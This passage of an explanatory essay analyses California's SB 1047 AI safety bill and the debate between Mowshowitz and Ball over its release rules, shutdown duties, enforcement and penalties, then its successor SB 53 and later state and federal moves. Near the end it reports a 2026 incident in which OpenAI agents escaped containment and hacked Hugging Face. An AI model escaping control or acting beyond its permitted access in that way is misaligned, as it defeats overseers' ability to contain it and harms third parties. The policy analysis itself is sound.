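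Mowshowitz answered that the law does not work that way. He expected the rules to extend NIST's, and California to review outside standards and decide which were "applicable". That would have been sensible, but the February text did not assign that decision to any office. The clause on industry practice and expert opinion, which was the most open-ended, did not include the word "applicable". Ball left the word out when he paraphrased the definition as "anything recommended by NIST".

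Legislators moved towards Ball's position on this point. By 16 April they had removed the academic, nonprofit and standards-setting sources and limited the rest to guidance relevant to managing the safety risks of potentially hazardous models. The California Legislature's final text of August required developers only to "consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance.

### Release

After training, Halden has to test its model under the protocol. If the results let it make a positive safety determination, it is then exempt from most duties and may sell access to the model or publish its weights. It must send the state a certificate with its methods and results, but it can do so up to 30 days after release.

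If the tests are inconclusive, Halden can still release the model with "reasonable safeguards and requirements". These must prevent people from using the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, or from building a derivative model that causes one. Halden must also ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that others can trace the model's actions and any resulting harm to the model and the user responsible. Each year, Halden's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, must certify compliance and describe the hazardous capabilities the model has or may have.

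Mowshowitz was astonished that a developer could still deploy a model without a determination. "You can still deploy it at all?!" he wrote. He reasoned that such a model would go beyond earlier ones and that its developer would have been unable to rule out a catastrophe, so he wondered what safeguards could make its release acceptable. He acknowledged that he might be misunderstanding.

Mowshowitz had overlooked paragraph (d)(3), which required developers not to release a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. A LessWrong commenter quoted the clause under his post and said a lot depended on the word "unreasonable". Another objected that chainsaw makers face no such test, and someone replied that bazooka sellers do.

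The Assembly committee thought even this ban might be too weak. Citing a dictionary, it argued that to "refrain" might only mean trying one's best not to release the model. That seems strained, since the clause said a developer "shall" refrain. A more serious gap bears on Mowshowitz's fear that the bill did not deal with existential threats. The ban on training covered harm by "the covered model itself", but the ban on release mentioned only harm by an individual using the model. The bill therefore prohibited training a model that might act on its own more clearly than it prohibited releasing one.

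### Shutdown and open weights

The February text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz read this as covering only the developer's own machines, which he thought defeated the purpose. He argued that in an emergency, a shutdown has to stop every copy, including those the developer doesn't control.

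Open-source developers feared that they would have to build a kill switch into models that other people had downloaded. The fear was understandable because the bill referred to "a person" without specifying which person. In early June an amendment replaced that phrase with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and excluded copies that people held under a standard open licence. The Chamber of Commerce found the new wording hard to interpret, so the Assembly committee simplified it. The final text covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, and told developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Mowshowitz thought open-weight models were getting a free exception to a safety rule they could never have met.

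The release duties were a much bigger obstacle for open-weight developers. If Halden publishes its weights, anyone can fine-tune away the model's refusals, and Halden cannot monitor users. It is hard to see what "reasonable safeguards" would then prevent misuse of a dangerous model. In practice, an open-weight developer would have needed a positive safety determination before release. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on the campaign site for the bill, likewise said that developers could open-source any covered model if they tested it and reasonably determined that it lacked the listed capabilities.

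Ball was therefore right that the bill would have blocked some open releases, but whether it would have "effectively outlawed" new open foundation models depends on how many could pass the tests. In May Mowshowitz believed he could give reasonable assurance that GPT-4, Claude 3 and the Gemini models of the time had no hazardous capability, even if users got past all their safeguards. An equally capable open-weight model should have been able to pass too. Mowshowitz accepted that the rule might one day limit how capable openly released models could be, at some unknown level above GPT-4. He saw that as a reason to support the bill, while Ball thought open models were good for both innovation and safety.

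Charles Foster, another critic, raised a harder case, in which one company releases a safe model, a second releases a dangerous one, and a third party cheaply combines them. Since "posttraining modification" included combining a model with other software, the first company might have been held responsible for the result. The final bill addressed this by excluding harms that the developer's own model had not materially contributed to.

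### From determination to exemption, and then to neither

The April text called the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may" in the clause on deciding whether a model qualified. This made it clearer that developers didn't need an exemption to train a model. The text also added a general duty for developers without an exemption to take any other measures reasonably necessary to manage the risks. In early June, "reasonable assurance" replaced the requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, and a new definition made clear that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

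Mowshowitz thought the exemption did "an excellent job" of sparing harmless models that the bill covered. The Assembly committee removed it two weeks later, and LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) dates the amended text to 20 June. Besides the supposed catch-22, the committee argued that the whole bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so exempting some of them entirely made little sense. This reasoning is more consistent, but without the exemption, a company behind the frontier whose large model was plainly weaker than a rival's safe model would have had to write a protocol and assess its model like everyone else.

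The California Legislature's final text required the developer of any covered model to set up security, a shutdown capability and a protocol before training. The developer then had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take "reasonable care" to prevent one. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which now included the risk of harm caused by the model itself. The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, whereas the February ban had applied only to "commercial, public, or widespread use".

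The duties before training that Ball had objected to now applied to every covered model, but the ban on training in (b)(9) was gone.

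## Who would have enforced the bill, and with what penalties?

SB 1047 split enforcement between a new Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology, which would have written guidance and collected developers' reports, and the state's Attorney General, who would have taken offenders to court. Mowshowitz covered the division in one sentence in February, writing that its "official business" included collecting reports and issuing guidance.

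### The Frontier Model Division

Section 11547.6 of the State of California's introduced text gave the division a longer list of tasks than that. It was to:

- issue guidance and standards sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks from hazardous models, including more specific versions of developers' duties
- accredit outside auditors, for three years at a time, to certify that developers followed those standards
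- review developers' annual certificates and publish summaries of them, along with anonymised reports of safety incidents
- advise the Attorney General on possible violations
- set up confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law
- describe which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency, and appoint a committee to advise the Governor on declaring one
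- appoint another committee on open-source AI, to write testing guidelines and look into incentives such as tax credits
- draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability
- charge fees to cover its costs

The division's guidance mattered most because it would have let the division add to developers' obligations without another vote in the legislature. Under the bill, a developer without a positive safety determination had to implement any applicable guidance the division issued, and its safety protocol had to meet any further criteria the division set. A developer that ignored a risk the division had identified could also lose its exemption.

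The division could not sue anyone, order a shutdown or block a release. Developers did not have to hire one of its accredited auditors, since the bill called for outside audits only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, thought this too weak. It wanted the bill to let the division audit developers or to require independent audits, so that companies would not be "grading their own homework". The Judiciary Committee was sympathetic and suggested that Wiener strengthen both the division and the Attorney General's role.

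Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposed the bill, wrote that it concentrated "power (even military power)" in the division, and his group circulated an appeal that said the division would have "police powers". Mowshowitz replied in May that this was simply false. He also denied that the bill created a new regulatory agency, because the division would be part of an existing department. That distinction is slight, since developers would have had to follow the division's guidance, and he conceded the same month that there were good reasons to be wary of such open-ended guidance.

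Ball worried about how the division might grow. In *Hyperdimensional* he noted that it would need expensive staff to write standards and regulations and advise the legislature, and he thought its fees might become "a kind of implicit tax on AI activity". The bill limited the fees to the reasonable cost of running the division, which could spend the money only if the legislature appropriated it. However, the limit applied to total fees, not to what each company was charged, and only a few companies would have been paying. Mowshowitz considered such fees normal but was willing to waive them for small businesses.

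### Lawsuits and penalties

Under section 22606, if the Attorney General had reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act, he "shall commence a civil action". A court could then order several things:

| Remedy | Condition or limit |
|---|---|
| Injunction, restraining order or similar order, including deletion of the model and its weights | Only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
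| Damages for people harmed, full shutdown of the model, or other appropriate relief | None stated |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for any later one, excluding labour |

Under the February version of the bill, a court could have ordered a model deleted only if there was harm or imminent danger, but it could have ordered a shutdown without either. This may have been a drafting slip, since the Judiciary Committee's summary of the March version applies the condition to shutdowns and damages too. The civil penalty had no such condition in February, so the state could have fined a developer for failing to write a safety protocol even if its model had never hurt anyone.

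Suppose Halden, the imaginary company from the previous section, spends $100 million on its model, not counting salaries. It risks a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a second. If the $100 million instead included $40 million in salaries, the limits would fall to $6 million and $18 million.

Defendants were "jointly and severally liable" for penalties, so the state could collect the whole sum from any one of them. A court also had to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would stop the state from collecting. Halden, for example, could not have avoided the penalties by putting its model in a subsidiary with no assets.

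### Were there enough teeth?

Mowshowitz called the fines "relatively limited in scope" and saw the injunction, which could require deleting the model, as the main remedy. He worried that in practice "there is not enough teeth here". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had endorsed the bill while calling for "legislation with real teeth".

The numbers support Mowshowitz on the fines. The bill's list of critical harms included cyberattacks causing $500 million of damage, and Halden's maximum fine for a first violation would have been 2% of that. The fines would also have shrunk as training became cheaper. A startup that matched Halden's model for $5 million would have faced a maximum fine of only $500,000 for the same violation, although its model could do as much damage.

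Having to delete a model would have hurt a company far more than a fine, because the company would have lost its investment and the income from selling access. But a court could not order deletion until there was harm or imminent danger, and deleting an open-weight model would not have removed the copies others had already downloaded. The bill set no limit on damages, but a company could not have paid more than its assets were worth.

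The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, thought the penalties broadly reasonable when the state could prove a violation, but objected that it often couldn't prove one. Nobody knew how to make frontier AI reliably safe, so a company might follow every rule and still cause a catastrophe. It would also be extremely hard to show that a safety plan had failed to give "reasonable assurance" if nobody had thought of a better plan at the time.

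Weil wanted strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm their models caused even if they had been careful. American law already applies this rule to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, because they remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. He answered the objection that this would discourage innovation by arguing that a model whose benefits exceeded its harms should still be profitable to build. That may be too optimistic, since the developer would pay for all the harm while much of the benefit would go to its customers.

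Strict liability does not help when a company cannot pay damages, so Weil also proposed compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in cases that came close to disaster. The Judiciary Committee had added punitive damages to the bill in April, but without guidance on when courts should award them or how much. Weil would also have tied civil penalties to a model's risk, which may have little to do with the cost of training it.

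By May, Mowshowitz also doubted the bill's strength because he thought it might shield developers from ordinary lawsuits, by letting them argue that they had done what the law required. The text gives this little support. The bill's duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws, and the division had to draft jury instructions for private lawsuits. In doing so, it had to consider how rigorous a developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar companies, and whether the developer had followed it. A good record on these points might have helped Halden at trial, but it would not have given the company immunity.

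### Perjury and honest mistakes

The February post missed the bill's criminal provision, the "penalty of perjury" attached to the certificate for a determination made before training.

Ball had already written that if a developer was wrong about its model's safety, whoever signed the certificate would be guilty of a felony, even if they had nothing to do with the harm. In his rebuttal in *Hyperdimensional*, he complained that Mowshowitz had ignored this, and said the signer risked four years in jail. But he also acknowledged that perjury usually requires a "knowingly false" statement, and asked how an uncertain claim about the future could be one. He suggested that the provision might not stand, but said he would still read the bill as written.

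That does not make his claim correct, because the word "perjury" in a bill has its legal meaning. Mowshowitz pointed out in May that California's perjury statute covers only statements that people know are false. The bill also required the signer to swear to the reasons for the determination, not to guarantee that the model was safe. An engineer would have committed perjury by inventing test results, but not by running honest tests that missed something.

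Mowshowitz added that prosecutors almost never bring perjury cases. This was less convincing, because his figures were for federal courts, and a false certificate under SB 1047 would have been a state crime. A reader also objected that rare prosecutions are the problem, because a government that wants to punish someone can pick an offence it normally ignores.

The version of 20 March added some protection for honest mistakes. A developer that made a good-faith error in its determination would still count as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. As the Judiciary Committee noted, the bill still did not protect a developer that relied on an "unreasonable" determination, so an honest mistake also had to be reasonable.

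In May Mowshowitz treated good faith as a complete defence to any claim under the bill. But the March clause covered only mistakes about the determination, so it would not have helped a company that had failed to secure its weights. Weil thought even this protection went too far, because the public would rely on a court's view of whether the developer's conclusion had been reasonable.

### Enforcement to the letter

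The argument about perjury was part of a wider disagreement over whether to rely on the common sense of prosecutors and courts. Ball thought that officials enforce plenty of laws as written, and cited the experience of people who had tried to build nuclear power plants in the United States in the past half century. He also believed that federal and state agencies had spent two decades stretching their legal powers as far as they could.

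The alternative did not reassure Ball either. Courts do soften laws, but only after slow and expensive litigation, which can bankrupt a young company before it gets a ruling. He also expected AI to become more politically charged, so it would matter more who had discretion over enforcement. He thought it strange to defend a bill by pointing to uneven enforcement, which almost nobody likes.

The February text supports Mowshowitz in two places. The word "shall" meant that the Attorney General would have been required to sue on finding reasonable cause, although deciding what counted as reasonable cause would still have taken judgment. Section 7, which he had dismissed as part of the boilerplate, required courts to construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, so a judge who was unsure about a clause would have had a reason to read it broadly. The Judiciary Committee was also concerned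 that so many of the bill's definitions and standards depended on what was "reasonable".

Neither man was entirely consistent. Ball left the bill's very broad definition of AI out of his criticism because he expected a court to narrow it. Mowshowitz said in May that imagining a malicious government was an excellent way to find flaws in a bill, and that he would like American law to be enforced more strictly and literally.

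He also gave a better defence of discretion than he had in February. If a rule leaves no room for judgment, companies can obey its wording while defeating its purpose, so the rule has to be much more restrictive to provide the same safety. This is a good reason to allow some discretion, but it leaves open Ball's question about who should have it. The bill partly addressed that question by requiring the Attorney General to persuade a judge before anyone paid a penalty. This would have restrained an overzealous official, but a company would still have had to pay to go to court.

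### California or Congress?

Mowshowitz began with doubts about state action, and feared that a California law might keep Congress from acting. Opponents preferred federal rules for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) argued that the federal government was already handling AI safety appropriately, and a group of trade associations warned of a "patchwork" of inconsistent state laws. Ball could not tell whether the bill applied only to companies in California or to any model distributed there, and the bill's definition of a developer did not mention location.

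Wiener told Mowshowitz in May that he would strongly support a good federal law that overrode his own. Mowshowitz still worried a little that California's members of Congress might want to protect the state's power. Eight of them later intervened against SB 1047.

In August 2024, legislators removed most of the bill's enforcement provisions. They dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, gave some of its work to a smaller Board of Frontier Models, and removed the criminal penalty for false certificates. Newsom later vetoed the bill.

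SB 1047's successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener presented it in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The law keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, a tenth of what Halden would have risked for a first offence under SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law had lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied.

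In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed. The February 2024 bill had no such minimum. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a covered model carried out a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested, which seems to fit the hack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

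California is now considering stronger powers than the Frontier Model Division would have had. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom has also signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, which partly revive the division's accreditation scheme.

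New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. The fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws was still going on in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a privacy group that has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025.

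Congress has still not passed a comparable safety law, as Mowshowitz feared, but state laws don't seem to be the reason. If anything, they have given companies that dislike rules that vary by state a reason to want a federal law.
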